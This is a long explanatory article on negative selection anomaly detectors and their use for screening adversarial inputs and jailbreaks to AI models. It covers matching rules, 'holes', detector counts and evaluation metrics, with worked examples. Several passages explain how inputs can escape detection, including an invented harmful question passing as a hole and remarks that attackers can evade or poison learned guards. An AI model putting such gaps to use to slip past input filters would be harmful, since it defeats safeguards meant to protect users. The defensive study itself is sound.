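# Negative selection detectors for anomalous and adversarial inputs to AI models, and the gaps in their coverage

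## How a negative selection detector works

Negative selection is a method of anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs that differ from those a system normally receives. A negative selection program starts from a sample of normal inputs, produces patterns that match nothing in that sample, and raises an alarm whenever a new input matches one of the patterns. Computer scientists took the idea from the immune system in 1994 to protect files against computer viruses, and researchers have since adapted it to image classifiers and language models.

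The people who build an AI model cannot test it on everything it will later receive. A company that runs a chatbot can collect millions of ordinary questions, but it has no examples of an attack that someone will invent next year. The main attraction of learning from normal inputs alone is that it does not require such examples.

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the reference data. If the reference data are photographs of skin lesions, a photograph of a truck is "far" out of distribution, and a lesion photographed with an unfamiliar camera is "near". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a model err. *Learning the principles of T cell antigen discernment* (2025), a paper on immune recognition, describes these alterations as very weak but well designed, and the general problem as still unsolved.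 A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give output that its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks contain strings of symbols that look nothing like ordinary text, but an adversarial image can look identical to a normal one, which makes it hard to catch with any detector that works by resemblance.

The self set is the sample of normal inputs used to build a detector. Non-self is every input that is not normal, whether or not anyone has seen it. A detector is a single pattern that matches nothing in the self set.

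### From the thymus to an algorithm

The immune system also has to work without examples, since it must respond to microbes that the body has never met. Its T cells carry receptors that the body assembles from randomly combined genes. In theory more than 10¹⁵ receptors are possible, according to the Nobel Prize's *They understood how the immune system is kept in check* (2025), and some inevitably fit the body's own proteins. T cells therefore mature in the thymus, an organ between the lungs, where those that bind strongly to the body's proteins die. About 2% to 5% of immature T cells leave the thymus alive, according to Stibor's *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection* (2006). The survivors circulate, and whatever they bind is presumably foreign. However, Rickard Sandberg, a member of the Nobel committee, said in The Scientist's *Peripheral Immune Tolerance Research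 Wins Nobel Prize* that many self-reactive cells escape into the body, which is why it needs a second safeguard. Regulatory T cells provide it by holding other T cells back. The computer algorithm copies the random receptors and the deletion, but not the regulatory T cells.

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, turned this process into a program that notices changes to files. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls their paper the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. The program works as follows:

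1. Define self. The program cuts the protected file into segments of equal length, and these segments form the self set.
2. Draw candidates. It generates random strings of the same length.
3. Discard those that match self. It compares each candidate with every segment and throws the candidate away if the two match under a chosen rule. Forrest and colleagues call this step censoring. Drawing continues until enough candidates have survived.
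4. Monitor with the rest. It repeatedly compares the file with the surviving detectors, and any match means that something has changed.

Forrest and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the 16-bit file 1011011100110000, which the program cuts into 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. In this example, two strings match if they agree in at least two neighbouring positions. The random candidates 1000 and 1100 both match the segment 0000, so the program discards them. The candidate 1101 matches none of the four segments, so it becomes a detector. If a virus later changes 0000 to 0100, the new segment agrees with 1101 in the second and third positions, and the program reports a change.

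In one test, Forrest and colleagues infected a DOS program with a simple virus called Timid, which overwrites the first five bytes of a file and appends about 300 more. The uninfected program consisted of 655 segments of 32 bits each. Two detectors missed the infection in 27% of trials, and ten detectors missed it in none. The setting was favourable because the virus added or changed about 76 segments, and matching any one of them was enough to detect it. More importantly, the self set was a fixed file, available in full. Forrest and colleagues considered the method most relevant to data that do not change over time, and they said its major limitation was the computation needed to draw enough random candidates.

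A detector that screens inputs to an AI model has only a sample of normal inputs as its self set, and most of the normal inputs that arrive later will not be in it. The detector has to generalise from this sample so that a new but ordinary question does not set off an alarm. How it generalises depends almost entirely on the matching rule.

### Two matching rules for strings

A matching rule decides whether a detector matches an input. Forrest and colleagues used the r-contiguous rule, under which a full-length detector string matches an input if the two agree in at least r consecutive positions. They used this rule instead of exact equality because a random string of any reasonable length almost never equals another. In symbols, a detector d₁d₂…d_l matches an input e₁e₂…e_l of the same length l if, for some starting position p ≤ l − r + 1, dᵢ = eᵢ for every i from p to p + r − 1.

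The number r sets how general each detector is. Forrest and colleagues calculated that two random 32-bit strings match with probability 0.050 when r is 8, but only 0.00014 when r is 16. With a smaller r, each detector covers more strings, but more candidates match something in the self set and must be discarded.

*A Formal Framework for Positive and Negative Detection Schemes* (Esponda, Forrest and Helman, 2004) introduced a second test, the r-chunk rule. Under this rule, a detector is a short string of length r tied to one position, and it matches any input that has that string starting at that position. For example, the detector 2|011 matches every input with 011 in positions two to four.

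Stibor gives an example small enough to check by hand. The inputs are strings of five bits, r is 3, and the self set has six members: 01011, 01100, 01110, 10010, 10100 and 11100. Each string contains three windows of length three, starting at positions one, two and three. The r-chunk detectors for each position are the three-bit patterns that no string in the self set has at that position.

| Window starts at | Found in the self set | Absent, so usable as r-chunk detectors |
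|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 010, 011, 100, 101, 111 | 000, 001, 110 |
| Position 2 | 001, 010, 101, 110, 111 | 000, 011, 100 |
| Position 3 | 010, 011, 100, 110 | 000, 001, 101, 111 |

This gives ten r-chunk detectors. An r-contiguous detector is a full five-bit string, and none of its three windows can appear at the same position in the self set, or it would match one of the six members. Only five strings qualify: 00000, 00001, 00111, 11000 and 11001.

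Both versions let the self string 01100 pass. Its windows are 011, 110 and 100, and none of them appears in the last column at the corresponding position, so no r-chunk detector matches it. No r-contiguous detector matches it either, because it agrees with each of the five on at most two consecutive positions. Both versions flag the string 00110. The r-chunk detectors 1|001 and 2|011 match it because it has 001 at position 1 and 011 at position 2, and the r-contiguous detector 00111 matches it because the two agree in the first four positions.

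The two rules can produce different results for the same string. The r-chunk detector 3|101 matches 01101 because the string ends in 101, which no self string does. No r-contiguous detector can match it, because a five-bit detector ending in 101 would need either 010 or 110 as its middle window, and both occur in the self set. Of the 26 strings outside the self set, the r-chunk detectors match 23 and the r-contiguous detectors match 20. The remaining strings are holes, meaning inputs outside the self set that no permitted detector can match.

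In *Negative Selection Algorithms*, Textor counts the matching detectors and uses the count as an anomaly score, instead of the yes-or-no output described so far. Under the r-chunk rule, 01100 scores 0, 01101 scores 1 and 00110 scores 2. A user can then choose the score that triggers an alarm. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more anomalies.

### Detectors as balls in space

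Many inputs are easier to describe as lists of numbers than as strings of symbols. A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and closeness means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two points' coordinates. In this version, a detector is a ball that matches every point inside it.

Stibor and Timmis, in *Comments on Real-Valued Negative Selection*, describe V-detector, a common form of the algorithm. It first scales all the data to lie between 0 and 1 and surrounds each normal point with a small "self ball" of fixed radius (the self radius), so that points very close to a normal example also count as normal. It then draws random points one at a time and discards any that lie inside a self ball or an existing detector. Each remaining point becomes the centre of a candidate detector, whose radius is the distance to the nearest normal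 point minus the self radius, so that it just touches the nearest self ball. The algorithm keeps the candidate if its radius exceeds the self radius, and stops once the detectors cover a chosen share of the space or reach a maximum number.

Suppose there is a single normal point at (0.5, 0.5) with a self radius of 0.1. A random draw lands on (0.9, 0.8), which is 0.5 from the normal point, so the new detector has a radius of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The detector flags an input at (0.9, 0.5) because it lies only 0.3 from the detector's centre. With one normal point in two dimensions, a few such detectors cover most of the square. Modern AI models work in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where the space is much harder to cover.

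The generated points can also serve as artificial examples of abnormal data. González and Dasgupta (2003), in *Anomaly detection using real-valued negative selection*, train an ordinary classifier to separate them from the normal examples. This lets people use conventional two-class methods when they have only normal data.

### Describing the normal region instead

Negative selection is one kind of normal-only detector, meaning an anomaly detector fitted to normal data alone. *Negative Selection Algorithm Research and Applications in the Last Decade* (Gupta and Dasgupta, 2021) lists about twenty alternatives, nearly all of which need only normal data. Most of them describe the normal region itself, while negative selection describes everything around it.

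Density estimation is perhaps the most direct method. It estimates how often normal inputs fall near each point and flags inputs where the estimate is low. Esponda and colleagues point out that the sample of normal inputs is often too sparse for this, since most of the events that a system must judge never appear in it. A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures the distance from a new input to the closest normal example and flags the input if the distance exceeds a threshold. A poor choice of distance measure makes its classifications meaningless.

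The one-class support vector machine maps the normal examples into a space of many more dimensions and finds a flat boundary that separates most of them from the origin and is as far from the origin as possible. A setting chosen in advance allows a small fraction of the normal examples to fall on the origin's side, so that a few odd ones do not distort the boundary. The detector flags any new input that falls on that side.

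The normal region is usually much smaller than the region outside it, so it is not obvious why a detector should describe the outside. In Stibor's example, a program could store the fourteen windows that occur in the self set and flag every string that contains any other window. It would flag the same 23 strings as the ten r-chunk detectors. Stibor and Timmis similarly point out that one can keep the balls around the normal points, flag whatever falls outside them, and skip the training phase.

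The best argument that Esponda and colleagues give for negative detectors is that they can be distributed across many machines. Each detector works independently, and a single match anywhere raises an alarm. A machine that holds only some of the detectors therefore misses more anomalies but raises no additional false alarms, whereas one that held only some of the normal examples would keep flagging ordinary inputs. Forrest and colleagues also wanted every site to have its own random set of detectors, so that an attacker who evaded detection at one site would probably fail at the next. These are real advantages for a network of separate computers, but it is less clear that they carry over to a single detector in front of a single model.

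All normal-only detectors learn from normal inputs instead of known attacks. Virus scanners that search for the signatures of catalogued viruses are a simple example of relying on known attacks, and filters trained on labelled jailbreaks are a more flexible one. Forrest and colleagues objected in 1994 that scanning for known patterns leaves a system open to novel attacks. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues make the same objection to current language model guards in *Trust The Typical* (2026), and train their own guard on safe prompts only.

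However, a classifier trained on both normal data and known attacks can learn what makes an input harmful, while a detector trained only on normal data can only measure how unusual an input is. A harmless question in a rare dialect may be more unusual than a carefully worded attack. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that a learned model of "normal" is only as complete as its training data, and that an adversary who understands how the defenders built it can evade or poison it.

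### Where a detector sits in an AI system

An input changes form several times as it passes through an AI model, and a detector can work on any of these forms. The choice of form determines which inputs count as similar, and often matters more than the choice of detection method.

The earliest point is the raw input, the characters of a text or the pixels of an image. The string rules apply here unchanged, and the detector needs no access to the model. Textor's example is a program that learns from legitimate e-mails and flags spam. However, the rules are sensitive to position, so one extra character at the start of a message shifts all the text after it and changes the contents of every window. Esponda and colleagues describe n-gram matching, which is closely related to the r-chunk rule but ignores position and checks only whether a short sequence has occurred anywhere in the normal data.

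Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A detector can treat a sequence of tokens as a string over a very large alphabet. When r = 3, an alphabet of two symbols allows eight possible chunks at each position, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion. An ordinary new sentence will often contain a sequence of three tokens that is not in the self set, so this kind of exact matching is likely to flag a lot of normal text.

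A model, or a separate smaller one, can also turn a whole input into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that inputs with similar meanings lie close together. Ball detectors and nearest-neighbour methods are natural choices here. The guard of Ganguly and colleagues works in such a space, so it can treat two differently worded requests for the same thing as similar. *Immuno-VLM* (2026) applies the idea to models that handle both images and text. It rejects random detectors in the embedding space as inefficient and instead uses a language model to describe things just outside the known categories.

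Finally, a detector can use the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes. This is a reasonable place to look for adversarial examples because an alteration that changes the model's answer must also change its activations, even if the altered pixels are almost indistinguishable from the originals. However, the developer needs access to the activations and will probably have to refit the detector whenever the model changes.

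### Measuring how well a detector separates

Most studies of these detectors report at least one of two numbers. Both require the detector to give every input an anomaly score, with higher scores for stranger inputs.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous input as more anomalous than a random normal one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. FPR@95 is the share of normal inputs that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous ones.

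Suppose a test contains ten normal inputs with scores of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and twenty anomalous inputs, of which eighteen score above 100, one scores 25 and one scores 15. There are 10 × 20 = 200 ways to pair a normal input with an anomalous one. The eighteen highest anomalous inputs score higher than the normal input in all 180 of their pairs. The anomalous input at 25 scores higher than two normal inputs, and the one at 15 scores higher than one. The anomalous input therefore has the higher score in 183 of the 200 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.915. This looks like a good result.

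To catch 95% of the anomalous inputs, the detector must catch nineteen of the twenty, which requires lowering the threshold to 25. Eight of the ten normal inputs score above that, so the FPR@95 is 80%, too high for a practical service. The two hard cases barely lower the AUROC because they account for only a tenth of the pairs, but the score of one of them determines the threshold. An attacker who can choose which kind of anomalous input to send is likely to choose the hard cases.

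## Inputs that no detector can match

A negative selection program can miss an anomalous input for two reasons. It may not yet have drawn a detector that matches the input, in which case more computing time will help. Or every pattern that matches the input may also match something in the self set, so the program has to discard them all. Such an input is called a hole, and the program will miss it however many detectors it draws.

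### Where holes come from

Under the r-chunk rule, a string matches no permitted detector exactly when each of its windows of length r occurs at the same position in some self string. If a string x has a window w at position p, and no self string has w there, then the chunk p|w matches no self string. It is therefore a permitted detector, and it matches x. The only chunks that match x are its own windows, so if each of them also occurs at the same position in some self string, the program must discard them all.

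A new string can escape because its windows can come from different self strings. The set of all strings that escape is the crossover closure of the self set. One can build any member by following one self string and crossing over to another wherever the two agree in r − 1 consecutive positions. The closure contains the self set, and everything else in it is a hole. *The Crossover Closure and Partial Match Detection* uses the closure to characterise how partial-matching detectors generalise from their sample.

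In Stibor's five-bit example, r is 3 and the self set is 01011, 01100, 01110, 10010, 10100 and 11100. The closure is small enough to list in full. Five windows occur at position 1, and each can be followed only by a window that occurs at the next position and overlaps it in two bits. For example, 010 can be followed only by 101, which can be followed by 010 or 011, so 010 gives 01010 and 01011. In the same way, 011 gives 01100 and 01110, 100 gives 10010 and 10011, 101 gives only 10100, and 111 gives 11100 and 11110. Of these nine strings, six are the self set and the other three, 01010, 10011 and 11110, are the holes.

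| Hole | Window at position 1 | Window at position 2 | Window at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10011 | 100, as in 10010 | 001, as in 10010 | 011, as in 01011 |
| 01010 | 010, as in 01011 | 101, as in 01011 | 010, as in 10010 |
| 11110 | 111, as in 11100 | 111, as in 01110 | 110, as in 01110 |

The r-contiguous rule leaves six holes, these three plus 01101, 10101 and 11101. The chunk 3|101 catches the last three, but no r-contiguous detector can end in 101. In general, the chunks in an r-contiguous detector catch every string the detector catches, so the r-contiguous rule never catches a string that the r-chunk rule misses.

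Positive selection, which describes normal inputs by keeping the patterns that match the self set, does not remove the holes. *Implementing Immune Repertoire Models Using Weighted Finite State Machines* (2023) compares it with negative selection. If both methods use every pattern available to them and score an input by counting matches, the two scores add up to the same constant for every input, under r-contiguous matching and several other rules. Both methods therefore rank inputs identically from normal to anomalous, and a hole in negative selection gets a fully normal score under positive selection.

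Holes also arise when the symbols are words. In an invented example, the self set contains two questions, "how do I kill a process" and "how do I find a neighbour", and each window covers two words. "How do I kill a neighbour" is a hole because its first four windows, from "how do" to "kill a", occur at the same positions in the first question, and its last window, "a neighbour", occurs at the same position in the second. With three-word windows, a detector can match it because neither question contains "kill a neighbour".

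The longer windows also flag many harmless sentences. "How do I find a process" is an ordinary question that is missing from the self set. With two-word windows it is also a hole, so it correctly passes. Three-word windows flag it because "find a process" is new. No window length lets this question through and stops the one about killing a neighbour, because both recombine the same two sentences at the same place.

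### Why a detector needs holes

Holes are the only inputs outside the sample that pass, so a detector without holes would flag every unseen normal input. The word "hole" suggests a defect, and Stibor therefore considers it misleading. Ideally, the holes would be all the unseen normal inputs and nothing else.

In *A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System*, Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest (2003) recorded 30 days of connections on a small office-like network and stored the 860 distinct ones. A simple program then flagged every connection not identical to a stored one, which left no holes. It caught 97.7% of attack packets but raised about 102 false alarms a day. LISYS, a negative selection system that uses the r-contiguous rule, caught 61% of attack packets and raised about four false alarms a day.

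LISYS has several other features that suppress false alarms, so its holes do not explain the whole difference. However, when Glickman and colleagues modified the simple program to accept connections close to a stored one and to learn from an operator's corrections, false alarms fell to around 20 a day, and the program still caught 80% to 98% of attack packets. Some tolerance for unseen inputs was worth having on this network.

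The choice of r sets the tolerance. When r equals the full length of the string, only exact copies of self strings pass and there are no holes. As r gets smaller, the windows from self strings become easier to recombine, and the closure grows. In *Revisiting LISYS*, Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman measured the effect on 49-bit strings representing connections on a network of six computers. They counted 478 distinct test strings that were absent from the training data. Detectors with r = 12 matched about 429 of these, or 90%, while detectors with r = 10 or r = 8 matched fewer. By then, adding detectors produced almost no new matches, so most of the unmatched strings were presumably holes.

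The test strings of Balthrop and colleagues included both attacks and new but ordinary traffic, so a match was not necessarily a correct alarm. The 90% figure shows only that longer windows leave fewer holes, which could contain either kind of string. It does not show that r = 12 was the best choice.

### How many holes there are

For a self set of N binary strings drawn at random, Stibor gives an approximate formula for the number of holes H, which the creators of the r-chunk rule derived:

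H ≈ 2ʳ × [1 − (1 − 2⁻ʳ)ᴺ] × Bˡ⁻ʳ − N

where B = 2 − ½a⁴ᴺ − 2a²ᴺ + 2a³ᴺ and a = 1 − 2⁻⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾.

The part before B is the expected number of different windows at the first position. B estimates the number of ways to extend a string by one bit so that the new window also occurs in the self set. It lies between 1.5 and 2, and a string of length l needs l − r such extensions. Multiplying the two parts gives the estimated size of the closure, and subtracting the N self strings gives the estimated number of holes.

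The formula is unreliable for very small self sets. With l = 15 and r = 11, it gives about four holes for a single self string, but the actual number is zero because the string has no other string to recombine with.

Stibor tested the formula at the same values of l and r by drawing random self sets of sizes from zero to 32,768, the total number of 15-bit strings, and counting the detectors and holes for each. The counts followed the formula well. The number of holes rose steeply with the size of the self set, peaked, and then fell almost in a straight line as the self set took up more of the remaining strings. According to the formula, the peak is about 22,000 holes, at about 8,500 self strings.

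At this peak, the formulas leave about 160 of the 10,240 possible chunks, and about 9% of the strings outside the self set are still detectable. Stibor slightly overstates the result by saying that the program can no longer generate any detectors and that everything outside the self set is a hole. For practical purposes, though, a detector that must miss more than 90% of anomalies has failed.

The failure occurs because almost no unused windows remain to serve as detectors. Each position has only 2,048 possible 11-bit windows, and 8,500 random strings contain each one about four times on average. In the same experiments, Stibor found that raising r closer to l reduced the number of holes and moved the peak towards larger self sets.

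Unlike random strings, ordinary questions or network connections resemble each other and use the same windows repeatedly, so they probably leave more windows free than the formula suggests. The formula also gives only the number of holes. How well a detector works depends on whether unseen normal inputs or attacks fall in those holes, so a detector with many holes can work better than one with few.

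### Where the holes fall

In *Generalization Regions in Hamming Negative Selection*, Stibor, Timmis and Eckert used two-dimensional data so that they could plot where holes occur. Their self set was 1,000 random points inside a shape in a unit square. One shape was an ellipse 0.2 wide and 0.4 high, and another consisted of two rectangles. A third data set was a bell-shaped cloud around the centre. They converted each point to a 16-bit string, with eight bits for the horizontal coordinate and then eight for the vertical. They then generated every possible r-chunk detector for each r from 2 to 13 and mapped the holes.

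The ellipse contains roughly 4,100 of the 65,536 possible strings, and the sample could include at most 1,000 of them. At least three quarters of the normal strings were therefore unseen, and a good detector would have had its holes among those unseen strings.

| Window length | What the maps showed |
|---|---|
| r below 8 | Holes fell outside the normal region |
| r from 8 to 11 | Holes fell inside the normal region, with the best result at r = 10 |
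| r above 11 | Detectors covered the normal region itself, so unseen normal points would set off alarms |

Stibor and colleagues attribute the lower limit to the coding. A window shorter than eight bits cannot hold a whole coordinate, so it records only fragments of a point's position. A ten-bit window at the first position holds the whole horizontal coordinate and the first two bits of the vertical one. This links an exact horizontal position to one quarter of the square's height, which may be why r = 10 followed the shapes best. When r is above 11, windows are so specific that a new normal point often has at least one that none of the 1,000 sampled points share.

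As further evidence, Stibor and colleagues joined all the self strings into one long string, cut it into blocks of r bits and measured how unpredictable the blocks were. The measure changed abruptly at r = 8. This only partly supports their explanation, because blocks of eight bits line up exactly with the coordinates, while detectors also use windows that start in the middle of a coordinate. They also judged the results from maps and did not report error rates. Still, the maps show that the best r depends on how the data are encoded, which a user may not know when the inputs are more complicated than points in a square.

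Even with a suitable r, numbers that are close together can have very different bit patterns. In eight-bit code, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, which differ in every position. Glickman and colleagues give a similar example, in which 7 shares more bits with 15 than with 8. The review *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (2008) describes the more general objection that binary matching rules do not capture how similar two pieces of data are in the original problem, so they generalise poorly from the self set and the detectors cover non-self poorly.

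The order of the fields also matters, a problem known as positional bias. Stibor and colleagues consider an input that combines two 8-bit coordinates with two 14-bit coordinates. A 12-bit window is too long for the 8-bit coordinates and cannot hold a whole 14-bit one. No single window length r suits both, and network data often combine fields of different lengths.

In LISYS, for example, each 49-bit string consists of eight bits for the local computer, then 32 for the remote address, one for the direction and eight for the type of service. Suppose that two local computers normally contact the same remote server, one for e-mail and the other for file transfers. If the e-mail computer starts a file transfer with that server, every 12-bit window in the new string occurs in one of the two normal strings. The connection is a hole because no window is long enough to include both the local computer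 and the service. Glickman and colleagues acknowledge that the basic layout of LISYS is based on the assumption that these two fields are unlikely to be related.

### Attempts to move or remove the holes

One remedy is to use more than one window length. *Anomaly detection system with hole coverage optimization based on negative selection algorithm* (2013) proposes r-chunk detectors with a variable matching threshold, intended to cover the holes. These can catch strings that detectors with a fixed r must miss, as three-word windows do in the illustration above. However, the self set does not show which holes are dangerous, so a program cannot use it to close the hole at "how do I kill a neighbour" while leaving open the harmless one at "how do I find a process".

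The better-studied remedy is the permutation mask, which Steven Hofmeyr, the designer of LISYS, introduced to reduce the number of holes. A permutation mask is a fixed rearrangement of positions that the program applies to every string before matching. Matching depends on neighbouring positions, so changing which positions are neighbours changes the holes. Hofmeyr took the idea from the diversity of the immune system's cells and proposed giving each computer on a network its own mask, so that an input that fell in a hole on one computer might be detectable on another.

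Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, in *On Permutation Masks in Hamming Negative Selection*, give a four-bit example with r = 3. The self strings 0001 and 1000 leave two holes, 1001 and 0000. Moving the first bit to second place, the second to fourth, the third to first and the fourth to third turns the self strings into 0010 and 0100. Their windows cannot recombine into any other string, so both holes disappear.

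The same mask can also create holes. If the self strings are 0010 and 0100, there are no holes, but the mask turns them into 1000 and 0001 and creates two. Whether a mask helps therefore depends on the self set. When it removes every hole, as in the first case, the detector flags everything except exact copies of the self strings, which is too strict for any task with unseen normal inputs.

To test masks on larger data, Stibor and colleagues returned to 16-bit strings that represent points in a square. They used two data sets, one with 1,000 points from a bell-shaped cloud and one with 1,000 points from a banana-shaped region, a common benchmark. They tried 50 random masks on each. Without a mask, and with r from 8 to 10, the holes lay in or near the normal region. With random masks, the holes were scattered across the square, and in some cases there were many more of them. Mixing the bits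 of the two coordinates had destroyed the information that kept the holes near the normal region.

Stibor and colleagues believe that finding a mask that preserves this information may be computationally infeasible, since the worst case requires checking every possible order, about 21 trillion for 16 positions. They do not prove that a faster search is impossible, and someone who knows what the bits mean could rule out most orders immediately. The original order in their data was already sensible, so a random mask had little to improve.

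Their experiment also tested one mask at a time, whereas Hofmeyr wanted to use many masks together. With many masks, an input escapes detection only if it is a hole under every mask. This should increase detection but also false alarms, because unseen normal inputs must also be holes under every mask to avoid being flagged.

Glickman and colleagues tested the combined arrangement on real network traffic, running LISYS on 50 simulated computers that each had their own random representation. Each representation replaced the value of each byte according to a random table and then rearranged the bytes, so it was not purely a permutation mask. They also ran LISYS with one random representation shared by all 50 computers. They repeated each version 120 times and found no significant difference in average performance.

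The varied representations did make false alarms more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3.87 per day, compared with 5.34 when all the computers shared one representation. The variation in detected attacks hardly changed. Glickman and colleagues suggest that the data may not have contained enough inputs that a single representation would miss, or that 100 detectors per computer were too few to reveal the benefit. On this evidence, the main advantage of using many representations is that a single bad one does less damage.

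## How many detectors strings require

Negative selection involves three quantities that can differ enormously: the number of detectors needed for a given coverage, the number of random candidates a program must draw to obtain them, and the computing time. The common objection that negative selection needs an exponential number of detectors mixes these up. Finding a few thousand detectors can take billions of draws, yet a program can sometimes classify inputs exactly as a billion detectors would without producing any of them.

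### From coverage to detectors and candidates

Let P be the probability that a random detector matches a random string. A single detector misses the string with probability 1 − P. If the detectors are independent, a set of |D| detectors misses it with probability (1 − P)^|D|, which is close to e^(−P|D|) when P is small. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure rate P_fail and solving for |D| gives the number of detectors:

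|D| = −ln(P_fail) / P

A candidate becomes a detector only if it matches none of the |S| strings in the self set. If these strings are random and independent, this happens with probability (1 − P)^|S|. The number of candidates that the program must draw is therefore:

|D₀| = |D| / (1 − P)^|S|

Forrest and colleagues derived both formulas in 1994. They pointed out that the first does not include the size of the self set, so a fixed number of detectors could in principle protect any amount of data. The second has the size of the self set in the exponent, so the computation required grows exponentially as the set grows.

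For 32-bit strings and r = 16, P is 9/65,536, or about 0.000137. A failure rate of 0.1 then requires 2.303 / 0.000137, or about 17,000 detectors. The number of candidates depends on the self set:

| Strings in the self set | Share of candidates that survive | Candidates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87% | 19,000 |
| 10,000 | 25% | 66,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 920,000 | 15 billion |

The last row's 17,000 different detectors cannot be found, because on average only about 4,700 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible 32-bit strings match nothing in a self set of 100,000 random strings. A program that draws 15 billion candidates will already draw most of the possible strings several times, so more computing time would not help. Even if the 4,700 detectors were independent, together they would match only about 47% of random strings.

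A longer matching window would reduce the number of candidates the program has to generate. Forrest and colleagues showed that this number is lowest when the probability that two random strings match is about 1 divided by the number of self strings. About 37% of candidates then survive, and the number needed grows only in proportion to the self set. For 100,000 self strings, raising the window length r from 16 to 19 brings the match probability close to this value. The program then needs about 160,000 detectors, but it can find them among about 670,000 candidates instead of 15 billion.

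The exponential growth therefore occurs only if r stays fixed while the self set grows. However, r also determines which unseen inputs pass, and the value that requires the fewest detectors may not let ordinary inputs through.

### What the formulas leave out

Forrest and colleagues checked their formulas with random 32-bit self strings and r = 8. In each of 1,000 trials per setting, they generated 46 detectors, replaced one self string with a random string, and tested whether any detector matched the new string. The predicted failure rate was 10%. With 8 self strings, they needed about 70 candidates to get 46 detectors, and the detectors missed 8.5% of the changes. With 128 self strings, they needed about 35,000 candidates, and the detectors missed 15.7%.

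The detectors did worse with the larger self set because they are not independent. In *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection*, D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman explain that fewer candidates survive as the self set or P grows, so the chosen detectors overlap more and cover less than the formula predicts.

The formulas also give an average over random strings, and some strings are much harder to catch than others. In the five-bit example from the previous sections, three of the five r-contiguous detectors match 00000 but only one matches 00110, so a detector chosen at random catches 00000 with probability 60% and 00110 with probability 20%. It never catches a hole. An attacker's input is not random, and if it closely resembles normal inputs, few of the permitted detectors are likely to match it. The program will then need many more detectors than the formula gives.

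Placing detectors far apart instead of drawing them at random would reduce the number needed. If no two detectors matched the same string, (1 − P_fail) / P of them would be enough, the fewest any method could use. In the 32-bit example, that is about 6,600 instead of 17,000. D'haeseleer and colleagues also estimate that 2ʳ detectors, or 65,536 here, are enough to match everything that any permitted detector can match. The number of detectors can therefore grow exponentially with r, but not with the size of the self set.

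The value of P itself caused some confusion. Early work used this approximation, where m is the number of symbols in the alphabet:

P ≈ m⁻ʳ × [(l − r)(m − 1)/m + 1]

The formula adds up the chances that a run of r matching symbols begins at each possible position, so it counts two strings twice if they agree in two separate runs. This cannot happen when r is at least half of l, because two such runs and the mismatch between them do not fit in a string of length l. For smaller r, the error can be large. With l = 49 and r = 4, the formula gives 1.47, which is too high to be a probability, while Stibor puts the correct value at about 0.82.

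Stibor therefore recalculated the 1994 estimates with a correct formula. But Forrest and colleagues had already warned that the approximation sometimes fails, and they used an exact formula in those cases. Their published value for l = 32 and r = 8 is 0.0502, whereas the approximation gives 0.0508. The 32-bit example above is also unaffected, since 16 is half of 32.

### Generating detectors without random search

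A program that draws candidate detectors at random throws most of them away. D'haeseleer and colleagues replaced random drawing with a method that constructs only valid r-contiguous detectors. The program first makes a table with an entry for every possible window at every position. Each entry is the number of ways to extend that window to the end of the string without using any window from the self set.

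The program fills in the table from right to left. At every position, a window that occurs in the self set gets 0. Any other window gets 1 at the last position and, at earlier positions, the sum of the counts for the two windows that can follow it.

In the five-bit example, 000, 001, 101 and 111 are unused at position 3, so each gets 1. At position 2, the unused window 000 can be followed by 000 or 001, so it gets 2. The window 100 also gets 2, and 011 gets 1 because only one of its two continuations is unused. At position 1, the windows 000, 001 and 110 get 2, 1 and 2. These add up to five, the number of r-contiguous detectors. To draw one at random, the program picks a number from one to five and uses the counts to build the corresponding string bit by bit.

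This takes time proportional to the size of the self set, but its lookup table needs space for all 2ʳ possible windows at each position. Later methods have similar time and memory requirements. The table below gives the main terms for binary strings, mostly from Stibor's comparison.

| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Random drawing | candidates × self strings | l × self strings |
| Counting table | (l − r) × 2ʳ | (l − r)² × 2ʳ |
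| Greedy placement, which spreads detectors apart | (l − r) × 2ʳ × detectors | (l − r)² × 2ʳ |
| Binary template | (l − r) × 2ʳ × detectors + 2ʳ × self strings | (l − r) × 2ʳ |
| NSMutation, an evolutionary search | 2ˡ × self strings | l × (self strings + detectors) |
| Table of all r-chunks | (l − r) × 2ʳ | (l − r) × 2ʳ |

The computing resources needed grow exponentially with r or l for every method except random drawing, where they grow exponentially with the size of the self set. Whether a method is feasible therefore depends on these values. For l = 32 and r = 16, a counting table has 17 × 65,536 entries, or about 1.1 million, which any computer can handle. Stibor gives r = 64 as an infeasible case, because each position would require about 18 billion billion entries.

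For language model inputs, a table of all r-chunks becomes infeasibly large at much smaller values of r because the alphabet is so large. The table has (l − r + 1) × |Σ|ʳ entries, where |Σ| is the number of symbols. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and r = 4, each position has 10²⁰ possible windows. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 997 window positions, so the table would have about 10²³ entries and take up about 12.5 billion terabytes even at one bit per entry.

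Stibor also concluded that the r-chunk rule is unsuitable for large alphabets because they leave fewer usable detectors for a given r. This result depends on Stibor's choice to hold the self set at a fixed share of all possible strings, up to 25%. A larger alphabet therefore meant a vastly larger self set, which left fewer windows available as detectors. Real samples do not grow with the alphabet. A million prompts of 1,000 tokens contain at most 997 million windows, about one for every 100 trillion possible ones. With tokens, almost every window is available as a detector, but there are too many to list.

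### The link to Boolean satisfiability

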